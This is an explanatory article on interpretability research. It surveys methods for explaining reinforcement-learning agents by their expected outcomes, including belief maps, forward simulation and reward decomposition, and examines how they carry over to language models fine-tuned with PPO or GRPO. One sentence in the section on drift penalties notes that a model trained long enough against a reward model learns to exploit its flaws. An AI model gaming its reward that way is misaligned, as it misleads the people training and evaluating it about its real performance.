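# Applying intention-based explanations from reinforcement learning to RL-fine-tuned language models

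## What is an intention-based explanation, and how are language models trained by reinforcement learning?

An intention-based explanation explains a reinforcement-learning agent's action by the outcome the agent expected from it. These agents are programs that learn by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, so we can ask whether the same kind of explanation works for them.

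Suppose a student asks a reasoning model (a language model that writes out long working before its answer) to integrate 2x·cos(x²). The model begins by setting u = x². The student asks, "Why did you try substitution here?"

One possible answer is that the expression contains x² alongside its derivative. Another is that substitution would turn the problem into the integral of cos u, which is sin u. Both can be true, but the first explains what in the problem prompted the step, while the second explains what the step was for.

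### Explaining by inputs and explaining by expected results

Much research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents gives answers of the first sort. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) sorts existing methods into four families, which identify the input features that influenced an action, the steps of an episode that mattered most for the final reward, the training examples that shaped the agent, or rules simple enough for a person to read. For example, Greydanus and colleagues mapped the pixels that mattered in Atari games by disturbing parts of the screen and observing how the agent's choices changed. Cheng and colleagues note that such methods often stop at low-level features and leave the higher-level decision unexplained.

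In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that why-questions are contrastive, in that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. A student who asks "why substitution?" probably means "why substitution instead of integration by parts?", and a contrastive explanation would compare what each method was likely to lead to. Miller also reports the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people explain intentional acts, such as choosing a book, by reasons, meaning the desires and beliefs the person acted on, and explain unintentional behaviour, such as a fall, by causes. According to Miller, statistics alone make poor explanations, so "substitution works nine times in ten" would probably leave the student unsatisfied.

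This preference can mislead people. In a 1944 experiment that Miller describes, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. If people do this for triangles, they will do it for a chatbot, so the fact that an intention-based explanation sounds right is very weak evidence that it is right. The explanation has to rest on something researchers can measure, and in reinforcement learning the obvious candidate is an estimate of what will follow an action.

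### States, actions and values

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in a *state*, takes an *action* and may receive a *reward*, which is a number. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When developers train a language model this way, the model is the policy and the state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus all the text generated so far. A *rollout* is one continuation sampled from a given state to the end of the episode, which here means the end of the response.

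In the integral example, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, we treat the choice of method as a single action, setting aside for now the difficult question of how much text should count as one action. The numbers below are invented.

| First move | Probability under the policy | Share of rollouts that end correctly (Q-value) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
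| Substitution | 0.75 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Integration by parts | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

The *Q-value* of an action is the average total reward that follows if the agent takes that action and then continues with its policy. The *value* of the state is the same average before the agent has picked an action, so it weights each action's Q-value by the probability of that action, which here gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. The *advantage* of action a in state s is its Q-value minus the state's value, or A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substitution has an advantage of 0.20 over the policy's average choice, and integration by parts has an advantage of −0.60.

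All of these quantities depend on which model continues from that point. A weaker model that often gets the algebra wrong would have a lower Q-value for the same first move.

Agents differ in whether they compute any of this when they act. Cheng and colleagues distinguish value-based methods from policy-based ones. A value-based agent, such as a Deep Q-Network (DQN), estimates a Q-value for every available action and takes the action with the highest. In the example, it would estimate 0.90 and 0.10 and choose by comparing them. A policy-based agent directly learns the probability of taking each action, here 0.75 and 0.25, and could act without ever representing how often either method succeeds. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are policy-based.

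### How reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model

Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, usually teach it to follow instructions by showing it examples, and then apply reinforcement learning. The result is an RL-fine-tuned language model. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two main sources of reward.

The older source is human preference. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model* to give the preferred response a higher score. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. If response 1 scores one point higher, that probability is about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score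 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 2.4 has no meaning on its own.

The newer source of reward is a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Developers train most of the reasoning ability in current models this way, though many recipes use both kinds of reward at different stages. The difference matters for explanation because it changes what the value of a prefix means. With a simple pass-or-fail check, the value is the probability that the response will end up correct, whereas with a preference reward it is an expected score on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

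Given a reward, the training algorithm has to work out which parts of a response deserve credit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm associated with the early versions of ChatGPT, does this with a second network, the *critic*. The critic is typically another copy of the language model with a *value head*, an output layer that produces a single number in place of a probability for each possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A round of training goes roughly as follows:

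1. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model or checker scores them.
2. The critic predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come.
3. The algorithm compares the actual reward with those predictions to get an advantage for each token.
4. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, while the critic's predictions move closer to the rewards that actually arrived.

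Lambert illustrates this with a response that earns a reward of 0.73. The critic's prediction rises from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last, so in the simplest version of the calculation the first token gets an advantage of 0.28 and the last gets none. Most implementations blend predictions over several steps. PPO also limits the size of each update. For each token it maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.20. Once its probability passes 0.24, raising it further no longer increases that token's term in the objective for that batch.

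DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model writes ten solutions to the integral and seven are correct, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one gets about −1.53.

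In the usual form of GRPO, each token in a response receives that same number. A solution that started with integration by parts, made no progress for a page and then recovered gets +0.65 on every token, as does one that went straight to the substitution. The group average estimates the value of the prompt (0.70 in the example) but gives no information about any later point in the response.

Many recipes also include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because reward models are imperfect and a language model trained against one for long enough will learn to exploit its flaws. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert shows that perfect training under this penalty would give each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied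 by e^(reward/β).

This makes it hard to infer expectations from the model's probabilities. If two responses earn equal reward but the starting model was ten times more likely to write one of them, that response would still be ten times more likely after perfect training. The trained model's probabilities reflect both what earned reward and what the starting model tended to write, so a high probability for "let u = x²" may partly reflect how often textbooks begin that way. The critic's predictions don't isolate reward either, because PPO usually trains the critic to predict the reward minus the penalty.

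### What developers use in 2026

Training without a critic is now the norm among developers who publish their methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the dominant baseline for training language-model agents. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent reasoning and agentic systems have no value network, because critics are computationally demanding and researchers came to distrust their estimates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that GRPO needs only about 60% of the memory that PPO does. It also notes that the details of what Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI do are not public.

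Some language models are still trained with a critic, though. The developers of the coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5 chose PPO for long tasks, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains why. Their software often splits one working session into several pieces with different prefixes, which makes it hard to form the groups that GRPO compares. A critic also lets them penalise a single bad tool call without penalising the whole session. Their critic receives extra information during training, including test outcomes. This helps training, but it means the critic's predictions may not reflect what the language model itself could have expected. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues for critics more generally, reporting that methods with a critic learn more from the same number of samples.

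The drift penalty is becoming less common, at least for reasoning. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to checkable rewards that are harder to exploit. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty for a different reason, which was that a second copy of the model would not fit in the memory of its two processors. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) also uses GRPO without the penalty, while *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) keeps it in its PPO runs.

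In several recent training recipes, developers first train specialist models by reinforcement learning, then train one final model to match them all on text that the final model writes. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

### The missing estimate

Explaining to the student what substitution was for requires an estimate of what was likely to follow from it. A DQN at least has Q-values to start from. Some explanation methods also have the agent learn a belief map, which records the future states it expects, alongside its Q-values.

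The finished language model has no obvious counterpart. If its developers used GRPO, they never trained a network to predict outcomes. If they used PPO, they did train one, called the critic, but Li and colleagues note that developers discard it after training. If they merged several specialist models, any critic they kept would predict the outcomes when a specialist continues the text, which may differ from the outcomes when the final model does.

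Even if we recovered a critic, it would give only part of the explanation. A score of 0.90 for substitution means that a correct answer was likely, but the student wanted to hear about the integral of cos u, which a single number can't describe.

Cheng and colleagues call the explainability of reinforcement learning for language models "an open challenge". They mostly treat the difficulty as one of tracing outputs back to inputs and training data. They report that influence functions, a leading technique for tracing outputs to training data, have performed poorly on large language models. None of their four families of methods starts from the expected outcome.

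## How do these methods recover the outcomes an agent expects?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 31 papers that explain an agent's action by its expected results and 54 that explain it by features of the agent's current state. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) makes the most direct case for the first approach. It argues that an agent's Q-values don't contain enough information to reveal what the agent expected, so developers have to collect that information while the agent is learning.

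Their agents are much simpler than language models. They play blackjack, balance a pole on a cart and drive a taxi around a small grid.

### Why the Q-value is not enough

Q-values alone don't always show which outcomes an agent expects, because two paths can lead to the same reward. Suppose a taxi is driving towards a wall, with a passenger waiting on the far side. Going around the wall to the north or to the south takes the same number of moves and earns the same reward. One taxi always breaks the tie by going north, and another always goes south. Their Q-values are identical, both at the turn and for every move leading up to it, so a program that reads only the Q-values has to give the same explanation for both taxis. That explanation will be wrong about at least one of them.

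This is value ambiguity, in which different expected futures have the same value, so we cannot tell from the value which one the agent expects. It can happen even without a tie between routes. For example, a guaranteed reward of 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing both have a value of 1.

Yau and colleagues state as a theorem that no general method can recover an ordinary agent's intended outcomes after training. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the proof gives a single counterexample, which doesn't show that such explanations are never possible. In reply, Yau and colleagues agreed that correct explanations after training are sometimes possible. For example, if there were only one way around the wall, one could identify it from the Q-values. They also conceded that for any particular agent there is a trivial explainer that describes that agent correctly and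 no others. The theorem therefore rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't rule out every explanation.

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) explain agents after training without looking at their Q-values or rewards. They record what an agent does in each situation and what happens next, propose a goal such as delivering soup, and calculate how strongly the behaviour supports it. This approach could tell the two taxis apart because one goes north and the other goes south. But it measures what the agent tends to bring about, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

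### Learning a belief map alongside the Q-values

Yau and colleagues have the agent learn a *belief map* alongside its Q-values during training. For each action in each state, the map records how often the agent expects to visit every state, and take every action there, from then on. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do in a Q-value.

In ordinary Q-learning, an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then updates its estimate:

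Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state, α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted Q-value of what it would do next. The belief map H uses the same rule with a different target:

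H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Each H(s, a) is a table of numbers. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, so the target is one visit to that pair plus the discounted visits expected from the next state.

Suppose a taxi starts on square A, moves to square B and then moves to its destination. The first move earns nothing and the second earns 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and every estimate starting at zero, the estimates for the first move develop like this:

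| Trips completed | Q-value of the first move | Expected visits to A | Expected visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| Many | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

After the first trip, the agent has learned that moving from B leads to a reward, but the Q-value at A doesn't yet reflect this. On the second trip, the Q-value at A and the expected visits to B rise together.

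They match exactly because of the paper's other main result, which is that multiplying each entry in the belief map by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the products, gives the Q-value. In the last row, that is 1.00 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90.

The proof is by induction. The Q-values and the belief maps all start at zero, so they agree. Now suppose they agree before some update. The update moves the Q-value and the belief map the same fraction α of the way towards their respective targets. Multiplying the map's target by the rewards turns the single visit into the reward the agent just received, and turns the next state's map into the next state's Q-value, because the two agreed before the update. The targets therefore agree, and so do the new estimates.

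This holds throughout training, even while the Q-values are badly wrong. A belief map can therefore accurately record the agent's mistaken expectation, which is its main advantage.

A map can agree with the Q-value and still be wrong. Square A earns no reward, so we could replace its entry with any number and the total would still be 0.90. Many maps fit the same Q-values, which is value ambiguity again. We have reason to trust this one because the agent built it from the same experiences as the Q-values, with the same choice of next action.

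The entries can also be ambiguous. With a discount factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit two moves from now or a 90% chance of a visit on the next move. The map also averages over possible futures, so if two squares each have an entry of 0.45 for the next few moves, it doesn't show whether the taxi will visit just one of them, or either both or neither.

The idea has a precedent in the successor representation, a record of expected future states that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the counterexample point also asked about it, and the authors replied that it was closely related, though Dayan had not used it for explanation.

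### What the belief maps showed

In blackjack, the agent sees its own total and one of the dealer's cards, and chooses whether to take another card. The consistency result assumes a fixed reward for each state and action, but stopping on 18 can win or lose depending on the dealer's hidden cards. Yau and colleagues therefore had to add separate end states for winning, losing, drawing and going bust, so that the reward depended only on which one the agent reached. The maps then showed the hands and results the agent expected. They also showed that it had learned that the dealer's visible card stays the same while the agent plays.

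The most useful example is a badly trained blackjack agent that plays too cautiously. Its Q-values show only that it rates stopping above taking another card, but its belief map shows what it expected to happen if it took one, which explains its caution.

In the cartpole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The authors used this task to compare belief maps learned in a table with ones learned by a neural network. The network's maps were fuzzier, and the authors suspected that the cause was a low learning rate or a poor mix of stored experiences. They presented the fuzziness as another insight into training, but a NeurIPS reviewer questioned whether the maps showed anything beyond an agent doing something reasonable.

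In the taxi task, the maps colour the squares the taxi expects to cross on its way to the passenger and then to the destination, with stronger colours for larger entries. To explain why the taxi chose one move over another, the paper subtracts one move's map from the other's. The result shows which squares the taxi expects to visit more after one move than after the other.

Discounting can still make the contrastive map misleading. Suppose the taxi is certain to cross a particular square whichever move it makes, but it would take three steps to get there after one move and five after the other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the square's entries are about 0.73 and 0.59, so the contrastive map highlights it even though it lies on both routes. This happened in one of the paper's figures, and a reviewer asked why the square was there.

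Contrastive explanations may also help people less than Miller's account of why-questions suggests. The user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that complete explanations, at least when reasonably short, were often preferable to contrastive ones and never worse.

The method scales poorly. The standard taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs. A full set of belief maps needs an entry for every combination of two such pairs, or 9 million numbers for a toy problem. A neural network can avoid storing the table, but then the belief maps are no longer guaranteed to be consistent with the Q-values. Updating a network's prediction for one state also changes its predictions for others, and the Q-values and belief maps may change in different ways. The paper suggests combining the maps with higher-level concepts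 but leaves this for future work. For text, those concepts might be outcome features, such as a solution's final answer.

Another reviewer asked for evidence that the maps show intent, and suggested building an agent whose intent was known in advance. The reply cited the badly trained agent and the consistency proof, but these show that the map matches the agent's Q-values, which is not the evidence the reviewer asked for. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a test closer to the reviewer's suggestion. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions, so they know each agent's goal. They then show people an explanation of one agent's action and ask which goal the agent was pursuing.

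### Why not just run the policy and watch?

The reviewers' more damaging objection was that it seemed easier to put the agent in the state in question, have it take the action, let it continue following its policy and record what happens.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, had already proposed a method of this kind. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method answers in four steps:

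1. It simulates the agent's own policy from the current state, using a model of how the environment responds to each action. If no such model exists, developers can train one.
2. It builds an alternative policy from the user's question by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour.
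3. It simulates the alternative policy.
4. It translates both simulations into concepts a person would recognise, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", and reports the consequences that appear in one and not the other.

The fading bonus is a sensible choice because it lets the agent depart from the user's suggestion when another action is worth more. If the method forced the agent to follow the suggestion, it would show what happens to an agent that can't respond to trouble.

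In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants preferred highly informative explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action. According to the paper, the best next move in its grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. Simulating several policies could also take a lot of computation when there are many possible states.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) criticises forward simulation on two grounds. First, van der Waa and colleagues focus on the single most likely sequence of events, which may not be very likely. If each of ten moves goes as planned 80% of the time, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Second, a learned model of the environment makes small errors at each step, and these add up over a long simulation. Running many simulations deals with the first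 problem, though any finite sample can still miss rare outcomes.

In response, Yau and colleagues used their badly trained blackjack agent to show that simulation and the belief map can disagree. In the belief map, drawing a card on 15 always leads to 20, whereas a simulation in the real game shows the agent drawing a range of cards. With an unlimited deck, 7 of the 13 equally likely card ranks would take it over 21. Someone watching the simulation would see the agent go bust more than half the time and would not know why it keeps asking for cards.

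Simulation in the real environment shows what is likely to follow an action, while a belief map shows what the agent's training led it to expect. The two should be close if the agent has learned its environment well, and a gap between them points to a fault in the training data.

The reply doesn't answer the whole objection, though. The reviewer had also suggested simulating the policy in a model built from the agent's own training data. In the blackjack example, every stored draw on 15 led to 20, so such a model would contain the same error, and the simulation would reveal it without a belief map. The map's remaining advantage is that it reflects every update to the Q-values, including those based on experiences the agent has since discarded.

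After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted that researchers could construct cases where the map helps but wanted evidence that such cases occur in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer also asked for this evidence, and said the paper should have stated from the start that it assumes the agent's picture of the environment differs from the real environment.

### Splitting the reward by source

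A Q-value can also be divided into parts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that many rewards are already sums of several terms. In the game Lunar Lander, for instance, the agent earns points for landing safely and for approaching the pad, and loses them for crashing and for burning fuel. Normally the agent learns from only the total. If it instead learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, these add up to the overall Q-value, and the difference between two actions' Q-values becomes a list of reasons for and against choosing one over the other.

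That list can be long, so there is a shorter version called the minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose firing the main engine beats doing nothing by 8 points for distance to the pad, 3 for speed and 1 for angle, but loses 4 for fuel and 2 for contact with the ground (the numbers are invented). The disadvantages add up to 6. The explanation includes the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them, which here is just distance to the pad. It also includes the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show why that advantage was necessary, in this case the fuel.

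The separate Q-values for each type of reward have to describe the same future. An earlier algorithm called HRA doesn't ensure this, because it learns each one as if the agent would go on to pursue that type of reward alone. In one test, an HRA agent directly below a treasure should have moved up to collect it, but it kept pushing into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while for any other move HRA predicted that the agent would later collect both the treasure and some gold. No single course of action could have fulfilled both predictions, though each made sense alone.

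Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by choosing the next action with the highest *total* Q-value and updating every part as if the agent takes that action. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. As with belief maps, the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

Looking at the parts also revealed problems that the total had hidden. Near the landing pad, avoiding a crash should have mattered most, but the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the extra rewards that designers had added to make learning faster, such as those for speed and distance. The HRA agents predicted large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative, which the researchers traced to the way the training software adjusted its step sizes.

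This method can show what kind of reward an agent expects, but not how the agent expects to earn it. The two taxis on either side of the wall would still look identical, because both expect the same reward for the same pickup. The method also requires a reward with meaningful parts, which a single pass-or-fail score doesn't have.

### Splitting the reward by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide the Q-value by when each reward should arrive. They illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to collect four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These are fairly close, but the schedules behind them look nothing alike:

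| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes offer 4 points in total. The drone prefers to go down because it reaches the coins sooner, so they lose less to discounting. Nobody could work out this reason from the values 3.26 and 3.52.

The agent's network produces these schedules with a separate output for each of the next N rewards and one more for everything after that. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, but you can't recover the schedule from that total. Training the network only to get the total right didn't teach it the correct schedule, presumably because any schedule with the right total would satisfy that objective. Each output had to be trained against its own target.

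They tested this on three Atari games, starting with DQN agents that other researchers had trained. The new agents scored about as well as the originals (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example), and training ran about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, the predictions showed a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot an alien. In Seaquest, they compared firing now with doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly later for doing nothing, and after that the two predictions were the same. The agent apparently expected to fire a moment later anyway, so the choice hardly mattered.

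Explaining an existing agent this way involves retraining, which produces a new agent that learns partly by imitating the old one. Strictly, the new agent's predictions explain only the new agent, though they are probably a good guide to the old agent's predictions if the two behave alike.

A reward schedule still doesn't show what the rewards are for. Ruggeri and colleagues address this by predicting the probability of chosen events at each future step. In their version of the taxi task, the taxi uses fuel and may get stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the method predicts that the taxi will pick up the passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it predicts that the taxi will refuel first and reach the passenger only after about eighteen steps. A user can see the plan and the fuel level at which it changes, which a Q-value would not show.

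The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. But the largest error in the predicted probability of a drop-off, averaged over ten runs, was 0.12 for actions the policy chose and 0.44 for actions it didn't choose. Contrastive explanations depend on predictions for both chosen and unchosen actions, and agents usually have less experience with the actions they avoid.

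### Does the agent use the prediction?

These additions differ in whether the agent uses the predictions to choose its actions. An agent with a belief map chooses by its Q-values, and the map is only a record kept alongside them, so deleting it wouldn't change the agent's behavior. In reward decomposition and temporal reward decomposition, the agent does use the predictions, but only after adding them together.

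In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin and colleagues (2020) build the outcome predictions into the agent itself. The agent first predicts how much of various features it will accumulate, then calculates its Q-values from those predictions. Changing the predictions can therefore change the action, so an explanation based on them is much more likely to describe why the agent acted. However, designers have to choose meaningful features in advance. The agent also combines the features in a complicated way, so it can be hard to tell how much each one contributed to a choice.

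It is difficult to say which method works best, because researchers seldom test them against each other. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that only 55 of its 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method. The methods do differ clearly in what they require and what they produce:

| Method | What it needs | What it returns for an action |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Access to training, few enough states to store, and a fixed reward for each state and action | Expected discounted visits to each future state |
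| Forward simulation | The policy, a known or learned model of the environment, and a way to translate states into concepts | Sequences of future states and their consequences |
| Reward decomposition | A reward made of meaningful parts, and a separate Q-value for each part | The expected total of each type of reward |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Training or retraining with extra outputs | The expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus a total for everything later |
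| Temporal policy decomposition | A list of events chosen in advance, and extra predictors trained on the agent's experience | The probability of each event at each future step |
| Embedded self-predictions | Features chosen in advance, and an agent built to calculate its Q-values from them | The expected amount of each feature |

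## What happens to the methods' assumptions when the agent writes text?

Researchers designed belief maps, forward simulation and reward decomposition for agents that drive taxis, play blackjack and land spacecraft. To apply any of them to a language model, we first have to decide what counts as a state, an action and a reward.

### Text generation as a decision process

The most common answer is that each token is an action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, survey how developers set this up, and the result looks quite different from the taxi task:

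| | Taxi | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions of the taxi and passenger, and the destination | The prompt plus all the text so far |
| Action | One of 6 moves | The next token, from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 150,000 |
| Effect of the action | Moves the taxi, or picks up or drops off the passenger | Adds the token to the end of the text |
| Reward | A small cost for each move and a reward for the drop-off | Usually a single score at the end |
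| Discount factor | Often below 1 | Nearly always 1, meaning no discount |

Suppose the prompt is x and the model has already written the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁. The state is sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the action aₜ is the next token yₜ, and the next state is sₜ with yₜ added to the end. The reward is zero until the model writes an end token or reaches the maximum length, and then a checker or reward model scores the whole response.

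Without a discount, a correct answer earns the same reward after 1,000 tokens as after 200. A discount factor of 0.999 per token would reduce a reward of 1 to about 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000, so training would favour short responses. Yang and colleagues note that developers rarely try this and usually control length by changing the reward.

Part of the reward can arrive before the end of the text. When PPO includes the drift penalty in the reward, every token also carries a small penalty that depends on how unlikely the starting model was to write it (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024, *From r to Q*).

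### Is the whole response a single action?

Some researchers treat the whole response as one action. The prompt is then the only state, and the episode ends once the model has produced a response and received a reward. They call this a contextual bandit. *SPPO* (2026) trains reasoning models this way, and its critic only has to estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem in the prompt.

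This view makes the student's question about substitution hard to answer. Choosing substitution would be one part of a larger action, so it wouldn't have its own Q-value. The complete response would have one, but it would equal the reward for that response because no further rewards would follow.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bandit view correctly describes how developers train most reasoning models. A state in text is only a record of the actions so far, adding a token has only one possible result, and GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. The paper shows that under these assumptions, GRPO amounts to sampling responses, checking them, and training the model to make the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This simpler procedure performed about as well as GRPO in experiments on school maths problems and a number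 puzzle called Countdown.

They also point out that equal credit relaxes the usual assumption that an agent makes intermediate decisions based on expected future rewards. If training never compared substitution with integration by parts, there is little reason to think the model chooses between them based on how well each is likely to work.

But training does compare them indirectly. In the integral example, GRPO gave each token an advantage of about +0.65 in a correct solution and −1.53 in a wrong one. Substitution led to a correct answer 90% of the time, so the tokens that introduced it would get an average of 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.1 × 1.53, or about +0.43. Integration by parts led to a correct answer 10% of the time, so the tokens that introduced it would get an average of 0.1 × 0.65 − 0.9 × 1.53, or about −1.31. A single solution can give a misleading signal about its individual steps, but over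 many solutions the better step gets more credit. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the general result that using the reward for the whole response in place of each token's advantage leaves the average update unchanged, at least before any clipping.

The two views also describe the same model. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that chooses responses also chooses tokens. Every prefix has a value, even if training never estimated it. Rafailov and colleagues observe that standard PPO already mixes the views, because the reward model scores the whole response while the critic estimates value token by token. Developers can also choose a unit in between, such as a sentence or a conversational turn, but the token-level description is enough to check the explanation methods' assumptions.

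### States that never come up again

A belief map needs a table of states, and the taxi task has only 500 states. If each state is a text of up to 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about 10^5,000 states. A full set of belief maps took 9 million numbers for the taxi task and would take about 10^10,000 for text.

Even with unlimited storage, the agent would have trouble filling in the table. It learns a belief map by visiting the same states repeatedly, but each new token makes the prefix longer, so a response can never return to an earlier state. Two responses to the same prompt share a state only while they match word for word. A taxi can reach the same square from the north or the south, and what it learns there applies either way, but two solutions that reach sin(x²) in different words are in different states, so a table would treat them as unrelated.

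The individual entries are easy to calculate. With no discount and no repeat visits, the entry for a future text is the probability that the model will write it, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But these entries are tiny. If every token in a 500-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact solution is 0.9^500, or about 10^−23. The total probability of all solutions that end in the same answer would be more useful, but there are far too many solutions to list.

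*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that an agent can learn much more slowly when its states never recur. In one test, an agent had to learn a sequence of ten correct actions, and any mistake sent it back to the start. A small network that saw its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while one that saw only its past actions hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

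They then trained language models on puzzles, replacing the growing text with the current state of the puzzle after each move. For the small model Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, from 2.5% to 76.1%. They suggest doing the same for programming, where the state could be the current code and test results, and for mathematics, where it could be the results proved so far. A belief map over states like these is conceivable, but someone has to define those states, and many requests to a chatbot have no obvious equivalent of a board position.

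*What Did You Think Would Happen?* suggests learning the belief map over a small set of concepts. In chess, the map might show that a move is likely to lead to a pinned piece. For text, the concepts could be features of the outcome. If a maths problem has one correct answer, three common wrong ones and the possibility of no answer, the table for each candidate next sentence shrinks to five probabilities.

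### An environment that anyone can restart

Forward simulation becomes much easier when a language model writes text alone, because it no longer needs a learned model of the environment. The environment only adds each token to the text, so no modelling errors can build up. All the randomness comes from sampling the language model's tokens.

We can also start a simulation from the middle of a response, because a language model will continue from any prefix we give it. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out that this is rare in reinforcement learning, and that Gym, a standard software library for training agents, only lets users reset an environment to its starting point. During training, VinePPO samples several continuations from a prefix and estimates the prefix's value as their average reward. If 14 of 20 continuations end correctly, the estimate is 0.70. *TPPO*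 (2026) used the same kind of estimate as a reference for its critic's predictions.

The continuations have to come from the same policy, with the same sampling settings. One of these settings is the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens. Suppose the probabilities of 0.75 for substitution and 0.25 for integration by parts apply at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.90 and 0.10. Even if the two Q-values stayed the same, the value of the prompt would rise from 0.70 to 0.82. Han and Hu also note that developers typically use separate programs for training and for generating text, and these can produce different token probabilities from identical parameters.

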